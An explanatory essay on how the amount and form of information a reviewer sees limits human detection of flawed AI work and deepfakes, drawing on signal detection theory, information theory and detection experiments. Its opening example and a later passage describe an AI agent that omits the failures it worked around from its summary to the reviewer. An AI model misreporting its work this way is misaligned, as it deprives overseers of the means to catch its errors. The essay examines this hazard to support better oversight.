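# How the Amount of Information a Reviewer Sees Limits Human Judgement of AI Output

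## What a reviewer sees, and how the ability to spot flaws is measured

People who check AI output rarely see everything that went into it. They read a transcript, watch a compressed video or skim a summary, and use that to decide whether a recording is genuine or a piece of work is sound. Their accuracy depends on their skill and on the information they receive. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed in the mid-twentieth century, provides measures of how well an observer separates a signal from noise. Information theory sets an upper limit on how much any partial view can reveal.

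Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task over many steps, to find out which suppliers raised their prices last year and to draft letters to them. Over five hours, the agent opens several hundred invoices and writes a script to extract the prices. The script fails on invoices in foreign currencies, so the agent skips them. It delivers a spreadsheet, forty letters and a half-page summary, which gives the number of suppliers and the average price rise but not the fact that invoices were skipped. A manager reads the summary, sees nothing wrong and approves the letters. The average is too low, because the suppliers who bill in foreign currencies raised their prices most.

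The full record of such a job is everything that could bear on the judgement: the finished spreadsheet and letters, the steps the agent took, and the invoices it worked from. The log of steps alone might run to 60,000 words. The view is the part or version of the record that the reviewer sees, which here is the half page. Channel bandwidth is how much of the record's information can reach the reviewer, and signal quality, medium, length and time all limit it. The skipped invoices are a subtle flaw, meaning an error that leaves the output looking plausible and that a reviewer can find only by checking the details or comparing the output with a source.

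Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. (Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems.) The manager in the example can intervene but has no reason to. Gaube and colleagues say that successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, the overseer's ability and the interventions available. A half-page summary can make errors undetectable without changing the overseer's ability or the available interventions, so the company still appears to have a competent person in charge.

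### Authentic or correct

A reviewer who calls an output "all right" may mean that it is authentic or that it is correct. A recording is authentic if it really is of the person who appears in it and was not generated by a machine. Work is correct if, for example, the figures are right, the code does its job, or the summary agrees with the document. An output can have either quality without the other. For example, a synthetic voice can read out an accurate weather forecast. In the invoice example, only correctness is in question, because the manager knows that a machine wrote the half page.

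The evidence that a voice or face is fake is mostly in the signal, such as a lip movement that does not match the sound, an odd breath, or a blurred edge along the jaw. Compressing the video or sending the voice down a telephone line removes some of that evidence, and a cleaner copy restores it. An error in a piece of work often lies in how the output relates to something outside it. For example, a program can run without a fault but solve a problem that nobody asked about. Similarly, the manager needs the invoices to find the wrong average in the half-page summary, and more time with the summary alone would not help.

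Experiments on fakes therefore apply only partly to the review of AI work. They are good evidence on what the two tasks share, such as the effect of short time or divided attention, and they allow unusually clean control, since an experimenter can lower a recording's quality in steps and change nothing else. They are poor evidence on how much a reviewer loses when a source is missing. The distinction between the tasks is not sharp, however. People sometimes reject a fake because the speaker would never say such a thing, which is a judgement about the world, and anyone can spot a column of figures that does not add up from the output alone.

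When the error lies outside the output, the reviewer may be unable to find it. In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) call users in this position epistemically dependent on the system, because they act on its output and cannot independently verify it. They propose giving users "defeaters", pieces of information indicating that the system is unreliable in a specific case. A line on the half page saying that the script had failed would have been a defeater.

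### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

To measure how well a reviewer spots flaws, an experimenter needs a set of items and must know which are flawed. The reviewer judges each one. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed or fake items that the reviewer calls flawed. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound or genuine items that the reviewer calls flawed. A hit rate means little by itself, since a reviewer who calls every item flawed has a hit rate of 100%. An experiment with only flawed items therefore cannot show how well a reviewer distinguishes flawed items from sound ones.

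Signal detection theory combines the two rates in a simple model. Each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Flawed items give more of it on average, but the amounts vary, so some sound items look worse than some flawed ones. The reviewer flags any item whose evidence exceeds a chosen cut-off, called the criterion. The verdicts therefore depend on how far apart the sound and flawed items lie on the scale of evidence and on where the reviewer puts the cut-off. A reviewer can move the cut-off at will, for instance in response to the payoffs for hits and false alarms, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains. Increasing the separation between sound and flawed items requires better evidence or a better reviewer.

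In the standard version both sets of items follow bell curves of equal width, and the formulas are short:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves. At 0 the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, gives the leaning. A positive value means that the reviewer tends to call things sound, a negative value that the reviewer tends to call them flawed. (In medicine "sensitivity" means the hit rate alone, which causes regular confusion.)

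Anna and Ben are two hypothetical reviewers. Anna flags 90% of the flawed items and 50% of the sound ones, while Ben flags 50% of the flawed items and 10% of the sound ones. Anna's d' is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28, and Ben's is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28, so they are equally good at telling flawed items from sound ones. Anna's c is −0.64 and Ben's is +0.64, which means Anna is suspicious and Ben is trusting. On a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound items, both score 70% correct. On a real workload where one item in twenty is flawed, Ben is right 88% of the time and Anna 52%. Ben scores higher only because most items are sound and he calls most items sound.

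If the reviewer rates each item on a scale of suspicion instead of answering yes or no, the experimenter can compute the hit and false alarm rates at every possible cut-off and plot one against the other. The area under that curve, the AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen flawed item gets a more suspect rating than a randomly chosen sound one. A reviewer who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect reviewer scores 1. Under the equal-width model, a d' of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a d' of 2 to 0.92. The AUC does not depend on any one cut-off, and its definition does not assume bell curves. However, it averages over cut-offs no organisation would adopt, such as one that flags half of all sound work.

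### A thousand outputs, fifty of them flawed

The base rate is the share of reviewed items that are fake or flawed. In an example with a base rate of 5%, 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed and 950 are sound. One reviewer has a full view and a d' of 2, and another has a narrower view and a d' of 1. Both have c = 0, so neither leans towards approving or rejecting. For comparison, a third person approves everything without reading it.

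| | d' = 2, c = 0 | d' = 1, c = 0 | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs caught, of 50 | 42 | 35 | 0 |
| Flawed outputs approved | 8 | 15 | 50 |
| Sound outputs wrongly flagged, of 950 | 151 | 293 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right | 22% | 11% | none |
| Accuracy | 84% | 69% | 95% |

The person who reads nothing has clearly the highest accuracy. When d' is halved, the reviewer catches seven fewer flawed outputs and raises almost twice as many false alarms. If each flag takes someone ten minutes to look into, the reviewer with the full view creates about 32 hours of further work and the reviewer with the narrow view about 55. Few organisations would accept that, and they would press the reviewer to flag less. If a reviewer with a d' of 1 moves c from 0 to 1, they catch 15 flawed outputs instead of 35. Their accuracy rises from 69% to 90%, so someone who tracked only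 accuracy would record a great improvement.

The problem gets worse if the reviewer tries to be right as often as possible. Sound outputs outnumber flawed ones by 19 to 1, so flagging an output improves accuracy only when a flawed output is more than 19 times as likely as a sound one to produce the evidence the reviewer sees. In the equal-width model, the most accurate criterion is therefore ln(19)/d'. With a d' of 2, this is about 1.5, and the reviewer catches 16 of the 50 flawed outputs. With a d' of 1, which reflects a poorer view, it is about 2.9, and the reviewer approves almost everything, flagging fewer than one output in the thousand.

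Weighting each error by the damage it does solves this problem. If approving a flawed output does k times as much damage as flagging a sound one, the best criterion becomes ln(19/k)/d'. The neutral reviewers in the table have the best criterion if k is 19, and they should be more suspicious if k is higher. None of this changes d', so d' or the AUC is the right measure for comparing two views. Predicting what will happen in use also requires the criterion and the base rate.

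### What an ideal reader can get from a summary

Suppose someone makes a view from the full record by cutting, compressing or summarising it, and consults nothing else. A basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then applies. Write X for the true state of the output (flawed or sound), R for the record and V for the view. Since V depends on X only by way of R,

I(X; V) ≤ I(X; R)

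where I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. However clever the summary, it cannot contain more about whether the work is flawed than the record did. The two sides are equal only if the view keeps everything in the record that bears on X. A short view can do that in principle. The catch is that whoever writes it has to know what bears on X.

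Suppose 5% of outputs are flawed, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about each one. The record includes the result of an automatic check that fails for 90% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. Learning that result removes 0.12 bits on average. If the writer of the summary mentions a failed check only half the time, at random, the summary removes only 0.04 bits on average. When the summary does mention a failure, the chance of a flaw is 32%, the same as for someone who saw the failure in the record. The information is lost when the summary mentions no failure. A reader who sees in the record that the check passed can put the chance of a flaw at 0.6%, but a reader whose summary mentions no failure has to put it at 3%, five times as high. Few people are that cautious about a summary that looks clean.

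The statistician David Blackwell proved a stronger theorem in the early 1950s, about decisions instead of bits. A view is a "garbling" of the record if some fixed procedure, possibly with random steps, could produce it from the record without knowledge of the truth. Blackwell showed that an ideal decision maker who has the record does at least as well on average as one who has the garbling, whatever the decision and however serious each kind of error is, because anyone with the record can produce the garbling and then act as its reader would. He also proved the converse, that if one view is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the other must be a garbling of it.

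The converse implies that most pairs of views have no overall ranking. For example, one half page might list the failed checks and another the invoices the agent used. Unless someone could reconstruct one list from the other, each will be better for some decision, so a designer of review screens cannot say which half page is more informative without specifying the decision.

Scientific papers are a familiar example of garbling. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that a paper turns a branching search into a linear story and drops failed experiments and implementation details. They cite work that replaced the story with a package containing the explored branches and the raw evidence. With the package, accuracy in answering questions about the research rose from 72.4% to 93.7% on PaperBench and RE-Bench, two sets of machine learning research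 tasks.

Both theorems apply only to views computed from the record alone, a condition people forget. If a second program looks up historical exchange rates and adds a note that the average cannot be right, the note contains information from outside the agent's log, and someone who reads both may well do better than someone who reads only the log.

### Why a real reader may still do better with one

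A reviewer with limited time may see only a small part of the record. Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, a figure that Xie and Alanwar cite, so the manager would need more than four hours to read the 60,000-word log of the invoice job. In ten minutes, the manager could read about 2,400 words, or 4% of the log. Suppose a single line records that the script skipped the foreign invoices. A manager who reads a random 4% of the log has a 4% chance of seeing that line. A 250-word summary takes about a minute to read and, if its writer mentions such things half the time, gives the manager a 50% chance of learning about the skipped invoices.

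A reader can learn more from the summary than from the full log without violating the inequality. The reader is one more stage in the chain, and what the reader absorbs is a garbling of whatever is on the screen. The inequality guarantees that a person absorbs no more about X from either text than that text contains. It does not rank what a hurried person absorbs from the summary against what the same person absorbs from the log, because neither is derived from the other. A hurried reader learns more from the summary when its writer selects information better than the reader would by skimming the log.

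A sensible manager would search the log for "error" or "skipped" instead of reading at random, and would do much better than 4%. Searching also creates a view, but one whose contents the reviewer chooses. This matters because the comparison above assumes that the summary's omissions are random. If the agent under review writes the summary and leaves out exactly the failures it worked around, the 50% drops to zero, which is worse than the 4% from reading at random.

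Economists call it rational inattention when people decide on incomplete information because getting the rest would take more effort than it is worth. The manager who reads only the half page may be making a reasonable choice, given what an hour of a manager's time costs and how often the agent goes wrong. But the company may be mistaken to count the manager's approval as a check on the agent's work.

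### Limits of the display and limits of the reader

A reviewer can therefore miss a flaw because the evidence was not displayed (a display limit) or because the reviewer did not take it in (a reader limit). More time with the half page would not have helped the manager, since the skipped invoices were not in it. Handing over the whole log would remove the display limit, but the log is more than the manager can take in. An experiment can often distinguish the two limits by keeping the display the same and giving reviewers more time. If d' rises, the reviewers were short of time. If it stays flat, the display limit is the more likely cause, though a lack of expertise would produce the same result.

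The best-known estimate of the reader's limit comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister count the actions that matter for a given task and calculate how much uncertainty about those actions the person resolves each second. A skilled typist produces two words a second, at five characters a word. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. A competitor in blindfolded speedcubing inspects a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solves it unseen. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the competitor takes in about 12 bits per second during the inspection. People who memorise a shuffled deck of cards at record speed reach 18 bits per second, and people who memorise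 binary digits reach about 5.

Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses collect around a billion bits per second, while human behaviour runs at about 10. By these estimates, most of what a display shows never affects what the reviewer does, and adding more to a crowded screen mainly gives the reviewer more to ignore. Zheng and Meister also describe "subjective inflation", the illusion of seeing a whole scene in sharp detail when vision is coarse a few degrees from the centre of gaze. Reviewers who have scrolled through a long log may similarly feel that they have read it, in which case their confidence does not indicate how much they took in.

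The number counts only choices that matter to a task. Hitting a key slightly harder adds no bits because the text stays the same, as Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. That essay, on brain–computer interfaces, distinguishes the capacity of an interface from the rate at which a person can use and confirm what comes through it. The number is also rough. In their survey, Zheng and Meister put choice reactions at about 5 bits per second, reading at 28 to 45, and recognising objects at 30 to 50, and they regard many of the individual estimates as good to within a factor of two. They add that information theory is no "magic bullet" for describing behaviour. Psychologists have long been wary of this too, and the review *Information Theory and Cognition* recalls warnings against applying the theory indiscriminately to psychology.

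According to Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement, which carries most of a person's information. This objection hardly matters for the review of AI output, because judging a summary is deliberate work. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei has called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks.

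The more serious mistake is to treat 10 bits per second as a limit on how well people can spot flaws. A verdict of flawed or sound takes at most one bit to express, and only 0.29 bits at a base rate of 5%, which a reader working at 10 bits per second could deliver in about 0.03 seconds. Finding the few relevant bits takes much longer. A 60,000-word log contains about 300,000 bits (at one bit per character), and reading it would take almost two hours even at 45 bits per second. The estimate therefore helps explain why nobody reads the whole log, but it does not predict anyone's d' on a given view. Sharper video may still help a slow reader, since compression may have destroyed the detail that reader needed.

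### Signal detection as an account of oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply these measures to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, by which they mean both inaccurate and unfair outputs, and that signal detection theory helps sort out what affects detection. Some factors change sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, while others change response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the same perceived evidence. They group the factors by whether they belong to the task, the system or the person. How much the reviewer sees, and in what form, fits most naturally with the task and system factors.

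Changing what a reviewer sees can affect both d' and c. Cutting a log down to half a page removes evidence, which should lower d'. Polished prose may also make the reviewer more trusting, which raises c. These effects need different fixes, because a warning to be careful might lower c again but cannot restore the missing evidence. If an experiment reports only accuracy, or only the share of flaws people caught, its results cannot be used to distinguish the two effects.

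Langer and colleagues also note that it can be hard to define an error. A classification can be checked against a known answer, but calling an output unfair requires first choosing a standard of fairness. A reviewer who holds a different standard will seem bad at detecting unfairness even if they apply their own standard well. Much ordinary AI work has the same problem. For example, whether a literature review that omits a minor paper is flawed depends on who commissioned it. Two experimenters who define flaws differently will therefore measure a different d' for the same reviewers shown the same information.

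Researchers have begun to use the theory for measurement as well as argument. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments on how the design of the information people see affects how they check data extracted by an AI. Jakob (2026), in *Detecting Gender Discrimination*, similarly moves from conceptual to empirical analysis of how people recognise discrimination. In medicine, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* concludes that physicians may find malfunctions hard to detect and that systems should display cues such as indicators of uncertainty.

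The approach has also reached scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. One such method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a human judge. The forum post *Can we trust the judge?* proposes using signal detection theory to model the judge in tests of debate, as part of an effort to reduce the judge's systematic errors. Calculating d' requires knowing which outputs are flawed, but scalable oversight is meant for work where nobody available can tell. Experimenters usually get around this by choosing questions whose answers they already know, keeping part of the record from the judge, and measuring how much of the judge's lost ability to spot flaws a method restores.

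## Political speeches shown as text, sound or video

A reviewer can be shown a recorded speech as a transcript, sound, silent video or video with sound. People might spot more fakes in the richer formats, because a forger can also make mistakes in the voice and the face. But media researchers describe a "realism heuristic", by which people trust video more than text because it looks more like the world. That would make a fake video more convincing than a fake quotation. A richer format could have both effects, since better detection is a rise in d' and greater trust is a rise in the criterion.

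*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. Another 41,313 people found the experiment's website on their own and took part in an open version.

### The same speech in seven forms

The experiment used 32 clips of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 21 seconds long on average, half of them genuine. To make the fakes, Groh and colleagues wrote scripts, had professional impressionists read them, and used a lip-syncing algorithm to fit the mouth in real footage to the new words, according to their preprint. Some speeches matched the president's known views and some contradicted them, so the political views alone were little help in identifying the fakes.

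Each clip existed in seven forms: transcript, audio, audio with subtitles, silent video, silent video with subtitles, full video, and full video with subtitles. Participants saw or heard each speech once, in a form the software picked at random. Differences in accuracy between forms therefore come from the form itself, not from the choice of speeches.

In Experiment 1a, 501 Americans judged the clips in spring 2021. They knew that half were fake and learned the right answer after each one. If they did not favour either answer, the hit rate equals the accuracy and the false alarm rate equals 1 − accuracy, so d' is 2 × z(accuracy). The last column of the table uses that assumption.

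| View | Accuracy | d' (no bias) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 0.35 |
| Silent video | 64% | 0.72 |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 0.99 |
| Audio, with or without subtitles | 81% | 1.76 |
| Full video with subtitles | 85% | 2.07 |
| Full video | 86% | 2.16 |

People who read a transcript did little better than guess, even though it keeps every word of the speech. Most of the usable evidence was in how the presidents spoke. With full video, participants correctly judged 85% of the genuine speeches and 87% of the fakes. These rates give a d' of 2.16, the same as assuming no bias, so that assumption holds up well here.

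Visitors in Experiment 1b, the open version, scored similarly on silent video (65%), somewhat lower on audio (74%) and full video (83%), and a strange 43% on transcripts. Half the items were fake, so a general bias towards answering "real" or "fake" could not push accuracy below 50%. These visitors must have called genuine transcripts fake more often than invented ones. That is conceivable, since the scriptwriters imitated each president's style and about three quarters of the visitors were outside the United States. But 43 is also exactly 100 minus 57, so a scoring or reporting error is possible too, and the transcript figure is weak evidence.

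An earlier experiment by Barari and colleagues found no difference between text, audio and video. It used only 6 fakes and 9 genuine videos. Some of the fakes were satirical, and viewers may have recognised the satire in any medium.

### Do picture and sound add up?

With sound alone d' was 1.76, and with the picture alone 0.72. Signal detection theory predicts what a viewer should achieve with both, provided that the two channels carry independent evidence. Suppose each channel gives the viewer a suspicion score, measured in standard deviations, and that fakes score higher than genuine clips by d₁ on average in one channel and by d₂ in the other. The best the viewer can do is to multiply each score by its channel's d' and add the results. On this combined score the averages for fake and genuine clips lie d₁² + d₂² apart, and the standard deviation is √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing one by the other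 gives

d'(both) = √(d₁² + d₂²)

For Experiment 1a, combining sound and picture as independent cues would give √(0.72² + 1.76²) ≈ 1.90, or 83% accuracy. Participants reached 86%. They would have scored 81% from the sound alone, so they did use both channels, and they seem to have got slightly more from sound and picture together than independent cues would allow.

The same sum works for two other combinations in the data, one that adds the words to the silent video and one from Experiment 3, which used newer fakes.

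| Combination | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video + audio (Experiment 1a) | 83% | 86% |
| Transcript + silent video (Experiment 1a) | 66% | 69% |
| Subtitled silent video + audio (Experiment 3) | 69% | 74% |

In Experiment 3, the subtitles and the sound both contain the words, so the sum counts the words twice and should be too high, but it is still five points too low.

A likely reason is that some evidence appears only when viewers compare channels. For example, the lips may move naturally and the voice may sound natural, but the mouth stays open on a "b". If an editor lays the genuine sound of one speech over genuine footage of another, neither channel alone shows any sign of tampering. Each has a d' of 0, so the formula predicts 0 for the pair, yet most viewers would notice the mismatch within seconds. Viewers of a silent video with subtitles can also compare the words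 with the lip movements, though less precisely.

Newer video generators also make mistakes in matching sound to picture. In *Omni-Judge* (2026), people rated clips from Sora 2 and Veo 3 lower for synchrony of sound and picture (3.41 and 3.60) than for picture quality (4.32 and 4.49). One Sora 2 clip has speech without matching lip movements, and one Veo 3 clip has the sound of typing while the hands stay still. In *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025), a test built on close-up videos of quiet sounds, an AI judge took some generated clips for real when they were silent but recognised them as generated once it had the sound.

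The calculation is rough, though, and the excess in Experiment 1a is small. If people favoured one answer when they heard only the audio, their true d' was higher than 1.76, and so is the prediction. This bias would have to be strong to close the gap by itself, with about 94% right on one kind of clip and 68% on the other. The formula also uses averages over 32 speeches of very different difficulty, and applying it to each speech separately could give a different result. The published numbers are also inconsistent. In the discussion of their results, Groh and colleagues give 82% for full video in Experiment 1a, which would put it just below the prediction. The gap in Experiment 3 is wider and is better evidence for a joint cue.

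### A genuine picture can make a false voice more believable

Experiment 4 isolated the picture's effect on trust. The team made a second version of each of the 16 genuine videos, in which an impressionist spoke the president's own words. They stretched and shifted the recording by hand until it matched the president's lips. The picture was real in both versions, so it contained no evidence about whose voice it was. The 206 participants judged whether they were hearing the president or an actor.

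Overall accuracy was 80% both with and without the picture, but the kinds of errors people made changed. On sound alone, people recognised about 85% of the actor's recordings and wrongly attributed 24% of the president's to an actor. With the picture, those rates fell to about 75% and 16%. These rates give a d' of 1.7 in both conditions, so seeing a real face made listeners no better at telling the voices apart. But c rose from −0.17 to +0.17, which means the face made them more inclined to believe any voice that went with it.

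So the realism heuristic does operate, at least in this experiment. Richer views still helped in the other experiments because the fakes there had flaws in the picture itself.

### Better voices, unknown base rates and people who are not looking

By 2023 the team could clone the presidents' voices with a commercial text-to-speech program. They also improved the faces and added room echo, camera shutters and background voices. In Experiment 2, 302 people watched full videos without being told how many were fake. They recognised 83% of the fakes with an impressionist's voice and 72% of those with a cloned voice, and they correctly judged 86% of the real videos to be genuine. Those rates give a d' of about 2.0 for fakes with an impressionist's voice and 1.7 for those with a cloned voice.

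The loss is clearer where people had only the sound. Audio beat subtitled silent video by 12 points in Experiment 1a and by 3 points in Experiment 3, where all the fakes had cloned voices. Much of sound's apparent advantage in 2021 therefore came from people recognising that a voice was an impression of a very famous man. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tested listeners on clones of strangers and cautions that the same clones might not convince someone who knows the speaker well, an advantage that reviewers lack when they check a recording of an unknown customer.

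People also still judged by content, with mixed success. The genuine video that viewers most often rejected in Experiment 2 shows Barack Obama caught on an open microphone talking to Dmitry Medvedev. In the most successful fake, a cloned Trump says he has phenomenal respect for women.

Experiment 3 varied the base rate. Each of its 1,006 participants judged 20 speeches, of which either 4 or 16 were fake, without being told how many. Overall accuracy did not differ measurably between the two groups, but the criterion did. Participants who saw 16 fakes were 7.2 points better on genuine speeches and 5.8 points worse on fakes, so they called both kinds fake less often. Someone trying to be right as often as possible should call speeches fake more often when more of them are fake. Groh and colleagues suggest that people do not expect so many fakes. Participants received no feedback during the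 task, so they had little chance to learn otherwise. A reviewer who never finds out which approvals were mistaken is in the same position.

The question in the experiments above prompted people to look for fakes, so Experiment 5 removed it. Two hundred participants read, heard or watched ten speeches and wrote down whatever came to mind, and three of the researchers marked which responses expressed suspicion. For full video, 32.4% of responses to fake speeches expressed suspicion, compared with 6% of responses to genuine ones. The rates were 13.0% and 8.6% for audio, and 7.3% and 4.8% for transcripts.

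If these figures are treated as hits and false alarms, d' for full video is about 1.1, not far below the 1.3 that corresponds to the 74% accuracy on the same material in Experiment 3. The criterion, however, rises to about 1.0. People who were not looking for fakes still separated them from genuine videos fairly well in what they wrote, but they mentioned a problem only when it was obvious. When a man's face and glasses visibly transformed in a test clip, 86.5% remarked on it. For audio and transcripts, d' was only about 0.2, so a warning would have helped little. Free remarks are an imperfect measure of people's verdicts, since a person may notice something odd and write about the politics instead.

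The effect of a warning was even starker in a conversation experiment with only 21 participants. Those who knew that their chat partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews this experiment among 30 studies from 2025 and 2026.

### Other comparisons of media

Most other researchers have found much weaker detection. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The abstract of the preprint, *As good as chance*, gives these averages:

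| Medium | Pooled accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% |
| Video | 57% | 48–67% |
| Image | 53% | 42–65% |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% |

Every interval includes 50%, and the intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the media means little. The intervals are this wide even though Diel and colleagues included only studies that used high-quality fakes. In the abstract, they also put the probability of detecting a fake at 39% and call this worse than chance. But 39% is a hit rate, which cannot show worse-than-chance performance without the false alarm rate.

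A pooled average also compares different fakes in different media. Giving people the same clips with and without sound is a better test. *As Good as a Coin Toss*, by Cooke and colleagues, did this as part of a survey of 1,276 people that imitated a social media feed. For 30 clips, accuracy was 50.7% without sound and 55.9% with it. In Groh's Experiment 1a, adding sound to silent video had raised accuracy by 22 points, but those participants knew the speakers, knew that half the clips were fake, got feedback and heard impressionists. Cooke's participants had none of this help, and their gain was about 5 points.

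Cooke and colleagues also compared two kinds of fake video. People recognised 49% of the fakes with synthetic picture and sound, and 43.4% of those with a synthetic picture and genuine sound. This fits the idea that each synthetic channel gives people another chance to notice a fake. Across all media, participants called 38.8% of the synthetic items and 35.4% of the authentic ones synthetic, so they barely distinguished the two (d' of about 0.1). Their higher accuracy on authentic items (64.6%, against 38.8% on synthetic ones) mostly reflects a tendency to answer "real".

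Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, report d' directly for people who judged whether posts were AI-made. It was 2.83 for social media posts with text and pictures, 0.87 for posts with text only, and 1.64 on average. Without bias, a d' of 1.64 means 79% correct, so their description of the average as slightly better than random guessing understates it. The cue that participants cited most for social media posts was a mismatch between text and picture, which again can be seen only when both are shown. The difference between 2.83 and 0.87 is hard to compare with Groh's because the posts varied along with the medium, and a program that illustrates a post badly creates a mismatch that a better program would not.

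The ranking of media also varies between studies. In the review by Ramos, all three voice studies found detection clearly above chance, as did 3 of 7 results for images and 2 of 24 for text. This suggests that voices are the easiest to detect, though three studies are few. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites one experiment in which people were right about 60% of the time on whether a voice was AI-generated, but took a clone for the same person as the original in about 80% of cases. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested the same 172 people on both media and found that they did much better on faces, with a d' of 0.85 against 0.20 for voices. Which medium is easiest probably depends on which generators are least convincing at the time.

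### When another channel adds nothing

In the formula for combining cues, an added channel in which fakes and genuine clips are indistinguishable has a d₂ of 0. The combined value, √(d₁² + 0²), is then just d₁, so the extra channel doesn't improve the viewer's chance of being right. A mismatch between the channels could still expose a fake, but a good enough forger can remove that too.

Some silent AI-generated video is already hard to tell from real footage. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 high-resolution clips and let them replay each as often as they liked. Participants judged 36% of the real clips to be AI-generated, compared with 79% of the clips that a program had animated from a still image and 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. These rates give a d' of about 1.2 for the animated stills and 0.2 for the Veo 3 clips.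 Since participants had sharp video and unlimited replays, they did poorly on the Veo 3 clips mainly because those clips had few detectable flaws.

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,203 students a set of 200 faces, half of them synthetic. The students scored 49%, with an AUC of 0.53, while the better of two detection algorithms scored 97%. The images contained evidence that the students could not use, so extra pixels would not have helped them. Students did better than the algorithms on video, where 1,901 of them scored 63% (AUC 0.67). The better algorithm scored 49%, largely because it called most genuine videos fake. The videos were older face swaps from a collection that the algorithms had not trained on, so the result is weak evidence of how well a purpose-built detector would do.

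*MOZAIC* (Raza, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that training matters. Its clips can have a fake face, a fake voice, both or neither. The voice converter preserves the words and their timing, so a fake voice stays in sync with the lips. General-purpose AI models had to say which of the four cases each clip was. The best model scored 35.6%, compared with 25% for guessing, and identified only 7.5% of the clips where only the voice was fake. Detectors trained on the same kinds of fake reached 98.4%, but when the researchers left one face-swapping program out of the training, the best detector fell to 78.3%.

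An extra channel can make a reviewer's judgement worse. The square-root formula assumes that viewers weight each channel by how informative it is, but people may not know how informative each channel is for them. Ivory's participants were about equally confident about faces and voices (3.74 and 3.79 on a five-point scale). Their confidence was somewhat higher when they were right about faces, but it was unrelated to accuracy for voices. If one of them judged a talking head whose face and voice were as hard as those in the experiment, ideal weights would give a d' of √(0.85² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.87, barely above the 0.85 for the face alone. Equal weights would give (0.85 + 0.20)/√2 ≈ 0.74, which is worse than watching with the sound off.

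## Telephone speech and compressed, brief or half-watched video

The bandwidth of a telephone line is the range of frequencies it carries. A call carries the same words in the same voice as a studio recording, but with fewer frequencies. Experiments on telephone speech and on compressed, brief or half-watched video keep the medium fixed and limit what people take in one way at a time. They therefore isolate the effect of each limit better than a comparison of text with video can.

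### Synthetic voices on a telephone line

In *Human vs Machine Spoofing Detection on Wideband and Narrowband Data*, Wester, Wu and Yamagishi (2015) tested people and a program on recordings sampled at 16 kHz and 8 kHz. A digital recording can hold only frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so halving the rate removed everything above 4 kHz. They also passed the 8 kHz version through a filter that imitates telephone equipment.

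Thirty native English speakers judged the 16 kHz recordings and 30 judged the telephone versions, all with headphones in a soundproof booth. Each listener heard 65 human samples and 65 artificial ones, five from each of 13 speech systems. Listeners had to imagine keeping an impostor out of a bank account. The d' and c values below are calculated from the published error rates.

| | 16 kHz | 8 kHz |
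|---|---|---|
| Artificial voices recognised | 91.6% | 87.5% |
| Human voices called artificial | 12.5% | 19.6% |
| d' | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| c | −0.11 | −0.15 |

The telephone line reduced listeners' sensitivity by about a fifth and hardly changed their response bias. Sensitivity fell more when they had to tell two human voices apart, where the error rates imply a drop in d' from 3.8 to 2.9.

The program beat the listeners, with a d' of about 4.2 at 16 kHz and 3.9 at 8 kHz. That small drop understates how much worse it did on twelve of the 13 systems, where its misses rose from 0.3% to 2.6%. The other system pastes together pieces of real recordings, and the program missed 98% of that system's samples at 16 kHz but only 48% at 8 kHz, which offset the losses elsewhere.

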